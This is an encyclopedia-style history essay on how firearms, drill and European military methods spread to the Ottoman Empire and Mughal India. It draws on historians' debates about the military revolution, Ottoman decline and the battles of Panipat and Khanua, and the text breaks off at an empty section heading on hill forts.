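# How Firearms and European Military Techniques Spread to Non-European Powers

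## Guns, powder and drill around 1500

Between the 1440s and the 1840s, states and peoples outside Europe took up cannon, muskets and, more slowly, the European practice of drilling soldiers to load and fire together. Some bought guns from European traders, captured them or had their own smiths copy them, and many rulers hired European gunners and officers to teach their men. Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese guns soon after the first ones arrived in 1543, while peoples in the Americas and in Africa south of the Sahara learned to use guns well but still depended on foreigners for powder. Historians have used these cases to argue about how large Europe's military advantage was and how long it lasted.

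Europeans did not invent the gun. Chase (2003), in *Firearms*, traces the earliest known gunpowder formula to a Chinese work probably of the 800s, and archaeologists have dug up a gun in Manchuria that dates from the 1200s. Europeans certainly had firearms by the first half of the 1300s. The Koreans and the Arabs got them in the same century, and the Turks, Iranians and Indians no later than the 1400s. The guns that Portuguese ships carried east after 1500 were therefore improved versions of a weapon that many peoples along the route already knew. By the early 1500s only Ottoman guns were comparable to European ones, and a Chinese military manual of 1644 ranked the Ottoman musket first for range and power and the European musket second.

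### Loading and firing a musket

The standard infantry firearm of the sixteenth century was the matchlock. Its barrel was an iron tube closed at one end, where a small hole led to a shallow pan on the outside. The soldier put a pinch of priming powder in the pan and loaded the barrel with the main charge and a lead ball. He clamped the "match", a slow-burning cord, into a curved arm on the side of the gun. When he pulled the trigger, the arm lowered the cord's glowing end into the pan and lit the priming, and the flash passed through the hole and set off the charge. "Musket" can mean any smoothbore shoulder gun of the period, including the lighter arquebus. The heavy Dutch musket of the 1590s weighed about 7 kilograms and needed a forked stick to hold up the barrel.

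Jacob de Gheyn's drill book of 1607, *The Exercise of Armes For Calivres, Muskettes, and Pikes*, breaks the musketeer's work into 43 commands, of which "Give fire" is the twelfth. In the full list, transcribed by Wiktenauer, an online library of old fighting manuals, eighteen commands separate the shot from the return of the ramrod to its place. The soldier takes the match, a burning cord, out of its clamp and holds it between his fingers, blows the pan clean, primes it, shuts it and shakes off the loose grains. He then turns the gun round, pours in the charge and rams it home. He still has to recover his forked stick, refit the match and level the gun. The match burns close to open powder throughout, so a sentry with his match in place had to cover the pan with two fingers to keep out sparks.

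A practised man could attempt about one shot a minute, and perhaps half the attempts failed. Rain could put out the cord or soak the priming. The flintlock, common from the late seventeenth century, replaced the cord with a piece of flint, which the trigger releases to strike a steel plate and throw sparks into the pan. It worked better in wet weather and did not need a match kept lit for hours beforehand. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, calculates how much this and other changes helped the French army. The inputs are round estimates, but the proportions are still informative.

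| Date | Gun | Attempts per minute | Misfires | Successful shots per gun per minute | Guns per infantryman | Successful shots per infantryman per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1600 | Matchlock | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 (in 1620) | 0.20 |
| About 1700 | Flintlock | 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| About 1750 | Flintlock, with ramrod and paper cartridge | 3 | 1 in 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

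The figures in the last column grow tenfold. Fewer misfires account for a factor of only one and a third, and faster loading, with powder and ball in a single paper packet, accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of two and a half comes from the bayonet, a blade fixed to the muzzle. It let every musketeer defend himself against cavalry, so armies could replace their pikemen with more musketeers.

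Early smoothbore guns were inaccurate. In 1988 and 1989 an Austrian team took fourteen original weapons from the armoury at Graz, most of them muskets and the oldest from 1571, clamped them in fixed frames and fired them 325 times. Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, in *Material Culture and Military History*, report that six of the ten long guns with usable results scattered their shots so widely at 100 metres that hitting a man-sized target was a matter of luck. A round ball picks up a random spin in a smooth barrel and curves off course like a sliced golf ball. It also slows quickly, losing most of its energy within 30 to 50 metres. The team used modern powder and electric ignition and removed human aim, so a frightened soldier lighting his powder with a burning cord would have done worse. They found no real ballistic improvement between the sixteenth-century guns and the eighteenth-century ones.

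The English soldier Humfrey Barwick claimed in 1594 that a musket could kill a man in the best armour at 160 metres. The Graz results make that very hard to believe. Muskets were more effective against a crowd. In eighteenth-century trials, soldiers shooting at a target the size of a battalion's front, some 30 metres wide, hit it with 60 per cent of their shots at 75 metres and 20 per cent at 300, though Krenn and colleagues suspect that even those figures overstate the guns' accuracy. Many armies still wanted muskets, partly because they cost less than half as much as crossbows and took fairly little training to use.

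### Cannon against walls

Medieval town walls were built high and upright, mainly to keep out men with ladders. Early cannon did them little damage. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, judges the first siege guns no more effective than the trebuchet, the counterweight stone-thrower that besiegers already had. In the early 1400s founders made much larger guns. Mons Meg, a giant gun that survives in Edinburgh, weighs over five tons and fired a 549-pound stone. Guns of this size were expensive, inaccurate and hard to move. Over the century powder became cheaper and stronger, barrels grew longer, and gunners turned to smaller guns that fired iron balls. Several of these guns could batter the same stretch of wall until it collapsed.

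By the 1430s and 1440s, towns that would earlier have held out for months were falling in weeks. When Charles VIII of France took his siege guns into Italy in 1494, the historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that they did in a few hours what had once taken Italians as many days. Such large guns favoured rulers with money over rebellious towns and barons, in Europe and elsewhere.

Italian engineers found an answer to siege cannon within a few decades. They built low, sloping, very thick walls behind a wide ditch, with projecting bastions from which defenders could fire cannon across the ground in front of the next bastion. These forts were nearly impossible to storm, and only a large, well-supplied army could hope to take one by siege. Overseas, the same design let small European garrisons hold trading posts on the coasts of Africa and India.

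### What drill adds

A thousand men with matchlocks are less dangerous than they look if each fires when he pleases, because most will shoot early and at about the same time, then stand with empty guns for a minute. A horseman can cover a hundred metres in a fraction of that time. Sixteenth-century armies protected their musketeers from cavalry by posting them beside a solid block of pikemen, where they could shelter, or behind walls, ditches or carts.

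Volley fire staggers the shots so that the enemy stays under fire while most of the men reload. The men stand in long rows, one behind another. The front row fires together, then goes to the back to reload while the next row takes its place. If reloading takes a minute and there are ten rows, one row fires every six seconds. Commanders in Japan and China have earlier claims to the idea, some of them contested, but the origin of the European version is unusually well documented. Parker's *From the House of Orange to the House of Bush* reproduces a letter of December 1594 in which Willem Lodewijk of Nassau explains the manoeuvre to his cousin Maurice, commander of the Dutch army. He had adapted it from an ancient treatise about men throwing javelins. He drew a diagram with dots to show the path of each row, warned that people might laugh, and asked Maurice to keep it from the English colonels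 serving alongside them.

The scheme works only if every man takes about the same time to load, turns the same way and does not run. It therefore requires drill, which is repeated practice until soldiers can load, fire and move together on command. In August 1595 Maurice had about 2,000 men, a third of his army, in a field turning, wheeling, and closing and opening their ranks. Within four years new recruits were practising two or three times a week. Parker thinks the Dutch first used the rotating volley in battle at Nieuwpoort in 1600, six years after the letter, but he infers this from eyewitness accounts of heavy and continuous fire. None of the accounts he quotes describes the manoeuvre itself.

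Willem Lodewijk's drill did not stay secret for long. De Gheyn's book came out in Dutch and English at once and soon in Danish, French and German, and by 1610 the ruler of Brandenburg had asked for and received two Dutch drill masters. But troops who knew the commands still needed practice to carry them out reliably. In Ireland in 1641, an officer ordered raw English troops to perform a countermarch, the turn to the rear on which the whole system depends. While they stood wondering which way to face, the enemy attacked, and the musketeers threw down their guns and fled. A buyer could get muskets and even the manual from a trader, but to have steady infantry he had to keep the same men together, fed and paid, through months of practice.

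### The military revolution thesis

Historians' belief in a lasting European edge owes much to the idea that a "military revolution" of guns, new fortresses and drill transformed European armies and states between about 1500 and 1700 and gave them the means to dominate other peoples. Michael Roberts proposed the original version, which covered European tactics between 1560 and 1660. Parrott (1985) writes in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War* that it went without serious challenge for some twenty years. Parker, at first a critic, broadened it into an account of Western expansion, in which the West's share of the world's land rises from 15 per cent in 1450 to 35 per cent in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914.

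Those percentages are weak evidence for the importance of guns, because much of the land that Europeans held by 1800 was in the Americas, where, as Hoffman points out, their decisive advantage was the diseases they brought. In the Old World, according to Peifer, Europeans had only a marginal technological lead over Mughal India, China, Japan and much of the Muslim world before the gap widened in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Scholars still disagree about exactly when it became large.

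### Four steps of adoption

"They had guns by 1550" can mean that a king owned three as curiosities or that his workshops turned out thousands. Comparing one people with another requires something finer, and four steps will do for most purposes:

1. First acquisition: a ruler or people gets hold of working guns, by purchase, gift or capture.
2. Use in large numbers: guns arm enough of the fighting men to matter in battles and sieges.
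3. Own manufacture: local workers make both the guns and the powder. Repairing foreign guns does not count.
4. Reorganisation: the army changes its recruitment, training, formations and pay to suit the weapon.

The adoption lag is the number of years between first contact with a weapon or method and a given step, so the same people can have a short lag for one step and a very long one for another. The steps can also happen in a different order, since warriors may rebuild their way of fighting around a gun that nobody in their country can make. A long lag may reflect weak incentives rather than inability. Chase argues that early firearms were of little use against mounted nomads, who could stay out of reach, so states with a steppe or desert frontier had less reason to adopt them. The fourth step differs in kind from the others because, as Peifer notes, importing European methods meant changing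 military norms and cultural practices as well as equipment, with radical consequences for the social order.

The third step is difficult without established ironworks and powder makers. English village blacksmiths made matchlocks easily, but they worked in a country that already had both. A gun barrel has to survive repeated explosions, and powder has to be pure enough to explode properly, which depends above all on a supply of refined saltpetre. According to Chase, only Europe, the Middle East, India and East Asia had the necessary metalworking and chemistry when guns first appeared.

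In an invented case, a people of 30,000 lives on a forested coast outside those four regions and trades hides and beeswax. A European ship calls, and the chief immediately buys six muskets. A rival upriver buys some too, so everyone wants one, and fifteen years later 2,000 hunters own muskets and shoot better than the sailors who sold them. The local smiths can forge a spearhead and replace a broken spring, but they cannot weld a barrel that is safe to fire, and nobody knows how to refine saltpetre. A workshop that tried to learn would spend years producing guns that were worse and more expensive than the ones on the ship, so nobody pays for it. After sixty years, the lag is zero for the first step and fifteen years for the second, and the third has not happened. When a war in Europe then keeps the ships away for two summers, the powder runs out during the first and the hunters go back to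 their bows.

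## Ottoman guns from the 1440s and the argument over decline

The Ottoman Empire never depended on visiting ships for its gunpowder. It began around 1300 as a small Turkish principality in western Asia Minor and spread into the Balkans during the next century. From then on it shared a land frontier with European armies, so its soldiers often faced new weapons within a few years of their appearance, and its rulers could afford to copy them. By 1526 the Ottomans had conquered Syria and Egypt and defeated the kingdom of Hungary. Between 1683 and 1774 they suffered a series of heavy defeats by Austria and Russia. Historians long blamed backward weapons, but this explanation became very hard to defend once researchers could read the foundry and powder-mill accounts in the Turkish archives.

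### Copying the wagon fort

Guns reached the Balkans before 1400. Şimşir (2022) writes in *The effects of the gunpowder technology* that Serbian troops serving the sultan in 1386 probably brought them into Ottoman ranks, and that the Ottomans had primitive cannon at their siege of Constantinople between 1394 and 1402. For several decades these guns made little difference. The sultan's army had cannon when it took Thessaloniki in 1430, but its men went over nearly intact walls with ladders and siege towers.

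The Hungarian wars of the 1440s changed this. The Hussites, religious rebels against the Holy Roman Emperor, had stopped armoured cavalry in Bohemia in the 1420s with wagon forts, lines of carts fastened wheel to wheel that sheltered men with guns and crossbows. An early Hussite wagon carried about twenty men, only two of them with hand guns. John Hunyadi, the leading Hungarian commander, studied the method and mounted small cannon on his own wagons. He used them in 1442, when he routed an army under the Ottoman governor of the Balkans.

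How much the wagons contributed is uncertain. In the fullest account of 1442, by the chronicler Antonio Bonfini, they circled the Ottoman right wing and fired on it from behind. Tóth (2026), in *The Wagenburg-warfare in the Army of King Matthias*, distrusts this story because Bonfini liked to borrow from other authors and a history of Bohemia describes the same manoeuvre. Tóth thinks the Hungarians adopted the Hussite wagon but not the Hussite tactics, and in later battles they parked the wagons behind the army as a refuge.

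Ottoman commanders still treated the wagons as dangerous. At the Zlatitsa Pass in 1443, Turahan, an experienced frontier lord, talked Sultan Murad II out of attacking them. The Ottomans captured Hunyadi's wagons after their victory at Varna in 1444. At Kosovo in 1448 they had wagons in the centre of their own line, and Hunyadi's night attack failed against them. Six years had passed between their first defeat by the new method and their use of it in a major battle. Şimşir believes that the captured wagons formed the core of a new Ottoman corps of artillery wagoners, though several other specialists hold that this corps only hauled guns.

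Ottoman cannon improved just as fast. In 1446 Murad took guns to the wall across the Isthmus of Corinth, and they were accurate enough to pick off its defenders. Şimşir reads this campaign as a warning to the frontier lords, semi-independent commanders whose raiding cavalry had done much of the empire's fighting. Their horsemen could do little against cannon and wagons, and the government deliberately gave the lords few guns. In 1451 the next sultan, Mehmed II, executed one of the greatest of these lords, and the others did not protest. The timing fits Şimşir's argument, but the Ottoman sources give no reason for Murad's campaign at Corinth.

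### The salaried army

In the fifteenth century, the Ottoman sultan kept soldiers on a permanent payroll, while most European kings hired them for a campaign and dismissed them afterwards. Ágoston (2023), in a chapter of *Global Military Transformations*, describes how the Ottomans added standing corps of gunners, armourers, gun-carriage drivers and bombardiers that century, long before their rivals did. These corps served beside the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, founded in the fourteenth century. To supply the janissaries, officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them for years. Janissaries lived in barracks and could not marry until they retired.

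Some janissaries, the Ottomans' best infantry, carried arquebuses in the first half of the fifteenth century, and most did by the middle of the sixteenth. Ottoman cannon became militarily important about fifty years after the first ones appeared, but arming most of the janissaries with guns took well over a century. The Ottomans had much less to reorganise than most armies, because they already had paid infantry who trained together.

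### How much the guns decided

General histories often credit firearms with the great Ottoman victories between 1453 and 1526. Ágoston (2013) doubts this in *War-Winning Weapons*, beginning with the sieges. Few states could make guns big enough to break walls, hauling them was slow, and gunners, shot and powder were always scarce. Garrisons usually surrendered because they ran out of food, men or hope of relief. Even Charles VIII's celebrated French artillery ran short of iron balls at Castelnuovo in 1494.

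At Constantinople in 1453, Mehmed II had the largest cannon yet brought to a siege, including one cast by the gunfounder Orban. His army also used older stone-throwing engines, and his miners helped breach the walls. He had more men and far more food than the defenders, and no army came to relieve them.

In the battles that followed, the Ottomans met enemies who had progressively more gunpowder weapons. At Çaldıran in 1514, Sultan Selim I fought the Safavids, the new rulers of Iran, who used no firearms in the battle. Earlier historians estimated that Selim had between 12,000 and 20,000 janissaries with superior firepower. Ágoston puts the number at 10,000, only about half of them with arquebuses. Their fire and the Ottoman cannon were deadly, but Selim also had twice as many men as Shah Ismail, the Safavid ruler. Ismail also made the mistakes of letting the Ottomans finish setting up their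 wagon fort, or *tabur*, and sending his cavalry straight at it.

Two years later, at Marj Dabiq in Syria, Selim met the Mamluks, the slave-soldiers who ruled Egypt. They had dozens of field guns and some men with arquebuses, but less firepower than the Ottomans. Their cavalry could not break into the *tabur*, which a Damascus chronicler compared to a fortified wall. They were also unlucky and badly led. Their sultan died halfway through the battle, possibly of a stroke. Some of their soldiers stopped to loot, and the governor of Aleppo changed sides with his troops.

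In January 1517 the new Mamluk sultan dug in his cannon at Raydaniyya, outside Cairo, posted matchlockmen and built a *tabur* of his own. Selim heard of the plan and marched around the guns. The Mamluks had copied the visible parts of the Ottoman system in a few months, but they still lost. The Ottomans' good intelligence and their army's ability to change direction at short notice were harder to copy.

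Selim's conquests enlarged the empire from about 880,000 to 1,490,000 square kilometres. The treasury's yearly cash income rose from 1.3 million gold ducats in 1509 to 4.9 million in 1527–28, and 42 per cent of the later figure came from Egypt. This money paid for the army that Selim's son Süleyman I led into Hungary.

### Firing by ranks

At Mohács in 1526 Süleyman destroyed the Hungarian army in an afternoon. Most European and Ottoman writers of the time credited the janissaries' muskets rather than the cannon. Süleyman's chancellor wrote that 4,000 janissaries stood in nine ranks behind chained guns and fired rank by rank. Börekçi (2006), in *A Contribution to the Military Revolution Debate*, compares this account with a 1558 miniature of the battle, in which a kneeling front rank reloads while the rank behind it shoots, but leaves open whether this was true volley fire or merely rapid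 fire. A diary of the campaign says the whole corps fired three or four times to stop the Hungarian charge, which would fit a few general salvoes as well as firing by ranks in rotation.

The evidence is much better for the Long War of 1593–1606 against the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Austria and what remained of Hungary. On 23 July 1605 the grand vizier, Lala Mehmed Pasha, ordered his army in Hungary to rehearse a battle before it attacked the fortress of Esztergom. Abdülkadir Efendi, secretary of the artillery corps, wrote that the janissaries stood in three ranks behind a line of chained cannon, with their matches ready. The first rank fired, then the second, while the men in front bent double to reload. When the third rank had fired, the first stood up and fired again.

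The janissaries kept their places and knelt, so they did not need the countermarch, in which each rank walks to the rear after firing. Börekçi calls the change evolutionary because they had already stood in ranks behind the *tabur* for generations. They also practised twice a week in Istanbul in 1596 and three times a week in 1604, about as often as Maurice of Nassau's recruits in the Netherlands.

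Abdülkadir was describing an exercise, so Börekçi relies on another miniature as evidence of volleys in combat. It was painted between 1603 and 1606 and shows a fight near Nicopolis on the Danube in 1597. One rank of janissaries is firing, the next is loading and the third waits with guns on shoulders. Börekçi is certain that this records a real use of volley fire. The miniature proves that the artist knew the technique by about 1605, but nobody knows whether he was at Nicopolis, so it is less certain that janissaries fired volleys there in 1597.

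Historians also do not know where the Ottomans got the idea of volley fire. They may have copied the Habsburgs or learned it from one of the Europeans who deserted to them during the war. Börekçi thinks they more likely worked it out themselves from their older habit of firing by ranks. They were using it within about a decade of Willem Lodewijk's letter of 1594, while most western armies did not use it in battle until the 1620s.

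### The case for backward weapons

Ágoston lists Carlo Cipolla, Bernard Lewis, Paul Kennedy and Eric Jones among the historians who hold some version of the older account. It says that Islam made the Ottomans too conservative to keep up with Europe, and that they clung to giant, clumsy cannon while Europeans moved on to light field guns. It also says that their metal was poor and their workshops could not produce weapons in quantity, so they depended on imports. Most of these claims can be checked, and Ágoston checked them against fortress inventories and the account books of foundries, saltpetre works and powder mills.

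The argument from religion has the least support. Ottoman rulers took up firearms soon after Europeans did and borrowed the wagon fort from a Christian enemy during a war. Kadercan (2014) adds in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation* that religion hardly ever stopped them from importing European military technology or allying with Christian states. After the great conquests, they continued to follow European innovations in firearms through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, according to Muslim Heritage's *A New Book on the Ottoman Military History*, a review of Ágoston's *Guns for the Sultan*.

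The Ottomans cast some giant cannon, but their foundry books, which list every class of gun, record far more small and medium pieces than large ones. The Imperial Cannon Foundry in Constantinople made two or three guns a day in the 1680s and 1690s, and its yearly output weighed between 300 and 600 tonnes. If both figures apply to the same years, and the founders worked 250 days a year, the average gun weighed at most about 1.2 tonnes, far less than a giant like Mons Meg.

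Besides the works in the capital, the Ottomans had eighteen provincial cannon foundries in Hungary, the Balkans, Asia Minor, Iraq and Egypt. They also had many provincial powder mills, so they did not have to haul guns and powder across the empire. Their powder mills could produce 600 to 970 tonnes a year in the sixteenth century and 760 to 1,000 tonnes in the seventeenth. They bought tin and lead from English merchants, but according to Ágoston they were self-sufficient in casting cannon and making powder until well into the eighteenth century.

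The charge of poor metal is the hardest to settle. Ottoman bronze cannon contained 8.6 to 11.3 per cent tin and nearly all the rest was copper, much like European ones. But careless casting can leave bubbles in even a good alloy, and Ágoston concedes that the alloy figures cannot rule this out. There is less doubt about hand guns. Ottoman smiths made musket barrels by coiling flat sheets of steel into spirals. These barrels were less likely to burst than European barrels with a seam along their length.

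Some historians have changed their minds, including Parker, who repeated parts of the older account in *The Military Revolution* in 1988 but revised those passages for the 1999 edition. In a 1999 essay republished by Weapons and Warfare, the historian Jonathan Grant compares the Ottomans with their neighbours instead of with France, England and Holland, and finds that they kept level with Venice and Russia. He also finds that Ottoman arms production fell behind western Europe's during the eighteenth century but caught up by its end. It is therefore safe to say that the Ottoman army had "sound weapons" in 1683, but less safe to say so for 1768.

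### Defeat in the field, 1683 to 1774

The Ottomans failed to take Vienna in 1683 and lost Hungary in the sixteen-year war that followed. Even at its end they were well equipped, since the inventories of their frontier castles list enough cannon and powder for long sieges. They also still knew how to take a fortress. They had captured the modern Habsburg stronghold of Érsekújvár in 1663, partly by the ancient method of burning out the timber foundations of its walls, and had taken Candia in Crete from Venice in 1669. As late as 1715–17 they recovered the Peloponnese from the Venetians.

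The Ottomans did far worse in open battle. At Zenta in 1697, a Habsburg army half the size of theirs inflicted more than 30,000 casualties and suffered 2,100 or fewer. The Ottomans had fought few field battles in the preceding century, when sieges dominated, and they lost most of their field battles in the war of 1683–99.

Ágoston looks to the soldiers for an explanation. The Ottomans were at war for 86 years between 1600 and 1700 and needed ever more infantry. The janissaries grew from about 15,000 in 1578 to 42,600 in 1606 and more than 70,000 in the late 1690s. The levy of boys could not supply such numbers, and the government gave it up. Taxpayers bought their way into the corps, while janissaries became craftsmen, shopkeepers and tax collectors. Only about a third of the men on the payroll could go on campaign. Another third served in frontier fortresses, and the rest drew pensions.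 By that proportion, the corps of the late 1690s could send perhaps 25,000 men to war, and most of them lacked the discipline and skill of their predecessors.

The provincial cavalry, horsemen who held grants of land revenue, also declined. They had made up most of the army under Süleyman, but by the late seventeenth century many could not equip themselves or did not answer the summons. The government replaced them with the household troops of governors and local strongmen, whom Ágoston (2014), in *Firearms and Military Adaptation*, describes as military entrepreneurs with private armies. The government could still field 80,000 to 90,000 men in the 1690s, more than Süleyman had usually taken on campaign, but they were not as good as the Habsburg troops.

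Kadercan argues that the sultans did not reform the army because the janissaries would not let them. European kings built standing armies only in the later seventeenth century, when their governments were already strong enough to control them. The Ottomans had created theirs some three hundred years earlier and stationed most of it in the capital, where it could install or depose a sultan. Osman II blamed the janissaries for his defeats and began to think about reform. They revolted in 1622, before he had acted, and he was murdered. Later sultans were more careful. The corps refused to adopt European drill and the bayonet, and it kept other units from adopting the drill.

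This argument is persuasive for the years after 1622, but it fits the Long War badly. Kadercan maintains that the janissaries met the Habsburgs' new tactics with larger numbers and no change in training, yet Börekçi documents exercises from these years, including the volleys of 1605. The corps could evidently learn when a vizier who knew the frontier drilled it for a particular enemy, but it resisted changes that threatened its organisation. One was the bayonet, which required men to fight in close order. Because the janissaries had no pikemen to turn into musketeers, the bayonet would mainly have helped them by letting them face cavalry in the open, away from the wagons.

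The Ottomans also faced more enemies at once. In the war of 1683–99 they fought Austria, Venice, Poland and Russia together. According to Börekçi, specialists now trace the fall in Ottoman power from the 1680s mainly to the strain that wars on several fronts put on supplies. This explanation is in some tension with Ágoston's account of full arsenals, although an army can have plenty of cannon and still lack fodder, carts and pay.

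Money became a greater problem after 1700. Aksan, in *Islam-Christian Transfers of Military Technology, 1730–1918*, connects this with the state's new system of selling lifetime rights to collect taxes. Much of the empire prospered, but wealth moved to the provinces and a few great households while the state's revenue fell. The government kept cutting the value of the janissaries' pay, and they mutinied repeatedly. Officials also drew income from the corps through corrupt payrolls, so it had protectors at court who did not want it reformed.

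After the war of 1736–39 the Ottomans got Belgrade back from Austria, and this success hid how weak their army had become. Austria, humiliated, rebuilt its command system. The Seven Years' War of 1756–63, in which the Ottomans took no part, forced similar changes on Russia. The Ottomans had kept up with Europe for three centuries largely by fighting Europeans, and in these decades of peace they fell behind in formations, drill and arms.

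Foreign advisers could not make the Ottoman army equal to its European rivals. The Comte de Bonneval, a French officer who had also served Austria, arrived in 1729, converted to Islam and reformed the mortar corps. When the Ottomans declared war on Russia in 1768, they were unprepared to campaign on the Danube and were very slow to assemble an army. At Kagul in 1770, Russian troops, many of them sick and exhausted, scattered an Ottoman army perhaps five times their number in about four hours. Sultan Mustafa III asked Baron de Tott, a Hungarian in French service, to organise mobile artillery during the war. The peace of 1774 confirmed Russia's southward advance. A mutiny in 1807 brought down Selim III's New Order army of the 1790s, and structural reform became possible only after Mahmud II destroyed the janissary corps in 1826.

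## Mughal India and its foreign gunners

The Ottoman method of fighting with wagons and guns reached northern India in the 1520s. Babur, a Turkish prince from Central Asia who had taken Kabul in 1504, used it in 1526 to defeat the sultan of Delhi. He founded the Mughal Empire, which came to rule most of the subcontinent. His two chief gunners were foreigners to India, and later Indian rulers hired Portuguese, Dutch and other Europeans. However, the empire did not depend on outsiders for its muskets, and it depended on them for only part of the work on its cannon.

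### Guns before Babur

India had firearms before Babur, who is often credited with bringing the first guns there. Rezavi's Blast from the Past, in *Introduction of Gun And Gun Powder in India* (2021), summarises the evidence, most of which the historian Iqtidar Alam Khan collected. Gujarat on the west coast, Malwa and Mewar inland, and the Bahmani sultanate of the Deccan, the dry plateau of southern India, all had firearms of some kind for fifty to seventy-five years before 1526. So did the Lodi sultans of Delhi, whom Babur overthrew. Duarte Barbosa noticed firearms in Gujarat and the Deccan between 1515 and 1518, but Portuguese ships had been visiting India for nearly twenty years by then, so his testimony cannot show that the guns were older than the Portuguese.

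Several sources indicate that India had artillery before Babur. Khan (1999), in *Nature of Gunpowder Artillery in India during the Sixteenth Century*, cites an Indian pilot who sailed to Lisbon with Vasco da Gama in 1499 and told a Florentine that foreign ships carrying short cannon had called at Calicut eighty years earlier. Eaton and Wagoner, in *Warfare on the deccan plateau, 1450-1600*, hold that cannon appeared in the Deccan before anywhere else in India. In a passage reproduced by the Indian History Collective, Khan concludes that primitive artillery was in wide use across India by the middle of the fifteenth century, but that the evidence for hand guns is not strong. Babur probably added a body of men with good matchlocks and a way of protecting them from cavalry.

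### Panipat, 1526

Babur described the campaign in his memoir, which Annette Beveridge translated as *The Babur-nama in English* (1922). When he crossed the Indus in December 1525, his officers counted 12,000 people, including traders and servants. Ibrahim Lodi, the sultan of Delhi, was commonly reported to have 100,000 men and about 1,000 elephants, an estimate Babur had no reason to lower.

At Panipat, north of Delhi, Babur prepared for a defensive battle. His men collected 700 carts, and he told his master gunner, Ustad Ali Quli, to tie them together "in Ottoman fashion", but with rawhide ropes instead of chains. Five or six large shields stood between each pair of carts, and the matchlockmen would fire from behind them. The houses of the town covered the right flank, and a ditch and cut branches covered the left. Babur left gaps a bowshot apart, each wide enough for 100 or 200 horsemen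 to ride out.

The gaps were essential to the design. The historian Pratyay Nath explains in *Global Military Transformations* that the Ottomans had stretched the wagon fort into a line across the front of the army. Heavy cavalry waited behind it to charge, and mounted archers at both ends rode around the enemy. Beveridge suggests that Ali Quli saw this arrangement at Çaldıran in 1514, but she offers no proof that he was there. Babur's other gunner, Mustafa, had the surname Rumi, which usually meant a man from the Ottoman lands.

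Carts and matchlocks were of little use unless the enemy attacked them, and one of Babur's officers doubted that Ibrahim would. Babur disagreed, contrasting Ibrahim with the Uzbek khans, Babur's old enemies in Central Asia. In 1512 the Uzbeks had looked at his fortifications at Hisar, decided they could not storm them and gone home. Babur thought Ibrahim too inexperienced to do the same.

For a week Babur's horsemen rode up to Ibrahim's camp and shot arrows into it. When the sultan finally attacked, his army advanced quickly but stopped when it saw Babur's line. Babur's mounted archers rode around both flanks and began shooting from behind, while Ali Quli and Mustafa fired from the centre. Ibrahim's men crowded together until they could neither charge nor escape. The fighting ended about noon, and one of Babur's men later found Ibrahim's body in a heap of the dead.

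William Erskine, an earlier translator, gave Babur 700 cannon in this battle because he took *araba*, the word for the carts, to mean gun carriages. Beveridge objected that Babur could hardly have hauled so many guns over the passes from Kabul without mentioning the trouble, and she thought his text was compatible with there being only two. She also called the victory a bowman's success. Babur's account supports her, since he credits arrows with driving back a troop that had an elephant and with stopping Ibrahim's charges. His only comment on the guns is that they shot well. The carts may have mattered more than anything fired from behind them, because they protected the centre and helped to halt Ibrahim in the open, where cavalry could surround him.

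### Khanua and the victory letter

The next year Rana Sanga of Mewar, the leading ruler among the Rajput warrior clans of western India, marched against Babur. The Mughal troops were frightened and spent 20 to 25 days on their defences. Mustafa built stronger carts, this time joined by chains, and labourers dug ditches where the carts did not reach. Ali Quli was jealous of Mustafa's work, so Babur posted Mustafa on the right wing, away from Ali Quli.

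Babur did not write his own account of the battle of Khanua in March 1527, but copied into his memoir the victory letter of his secretary, Shaikh Zain. Shaikh Zain gave firearms a much larger part than Babur had in his account of Panipat. According to the letter, Mustafa brought his carts forward and broke the enemy's ranks with gunfire, and a matchlock killed Hasan Khan of Mewat, one of Sanga's chief allies. The letter is full of court rhetoric, and its figure of 201,000 for the enemy rests on a customary formula for converting land revenue into horsemen. But Shaikh Zain had no obvious reason to invent the gunners' work, and he also credited Babur's household troops, who rode out on both sides of the matchlockmen when the battle had dragged on too long.

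### Casting, aiming and command

In October 1526 Babur went to watch Ali Quli cast a mortar for use against forts that still held out. Eight furnaces stood around the mould, each with a channel for the molten metal. The metal stopped flowing from one furnace after another before the mould was full, and Ali Quli was so distressed that he wanted to throw himself into the molten metal. Babur comforted him and gave him a robe of honour. When the mould had cooled, the part that held the stone ball was sound, and Ali Quli cast the powder chamber separately. In February 1527 the finished mortar threw a stone 1,600 paces.

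Its eight furnaces suggest a weakness in Indian gunfounding. According to research Khan cites, Indian furnaces were inefficient because of primitive bellows, the local clay and the use of charcoal. If each furnace could melt only a little metal, a founder had to coordinate several, and a miscalculation about any of them could ruin the gun.

Even so, rulers in India soon had plenty of cannon. Sher Shah, the Afghan who took northern India from Babur's son Humayun in 1540, made guns at the siege of Raisen in 1543 from copper he requisitioned in the market and from his troopers' household pots. His son Islam Shah had guns so heavy that each took 1,000 to 2,000 men to drag. Akbar, Babur's grandson, who reigned from 1556 to 1605, still had fifty of Islam Shah's large guns at Agra in about 1572. The metal and labour were Indian, though foreign founders may have directed some of the work.

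Muskets did not require foreign makers. Iron and saltpetre were easy to find, and saltpetre was especially plentiful in Bengal. Nath describes village blacksmiths as mass producers of matchlocks. Peasants who had served as archers in the winter campaigning season switched to matchlocks. Some communities, such as the Purabiyas and Baksariyas, specialised in musketry and hired themselves out to large states.

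Foreigners were most in demand as gunners. Ottoman soldiers came to India's west coast in the early sixteenth century, when several sultans there were allied with the Ottomans against the Portuguese. Portuguese deserters followed, often bringing guns stolen from their own arsenals, and local craftsmen copied and altered these weapons. Dutch, French, English, Italian and German soldiers joined them in the seventeenth century. Both small coastal states and large empires valued these men as musketeers and artillerymen. Hiring someone with years of experience aiming heavy guns was probably quicker than training a beginner.

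The emperor and his nobles kept command of the armies. At Khanua, Mustafa served in Humayun's wing, and Babur himself ordered the carts of the centre forward. Akbar gave every commander a numbered rank and personally appointed the commandants of individual fortresses. Some leading Mughal generals were immigrants, including the Persians Bairam Khan and Mir Jumla, but rulers did not employ them as gun technicians. De la Garza (2016), in *The Mughal Empire at War*, calls the Mughals "informed consumers, not simple imitators". The phrase fits an empire that hired foreigners for their skill with heavy guns but drew most of its musketeers and muskets from Indian villages.

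### Guns against hill forts

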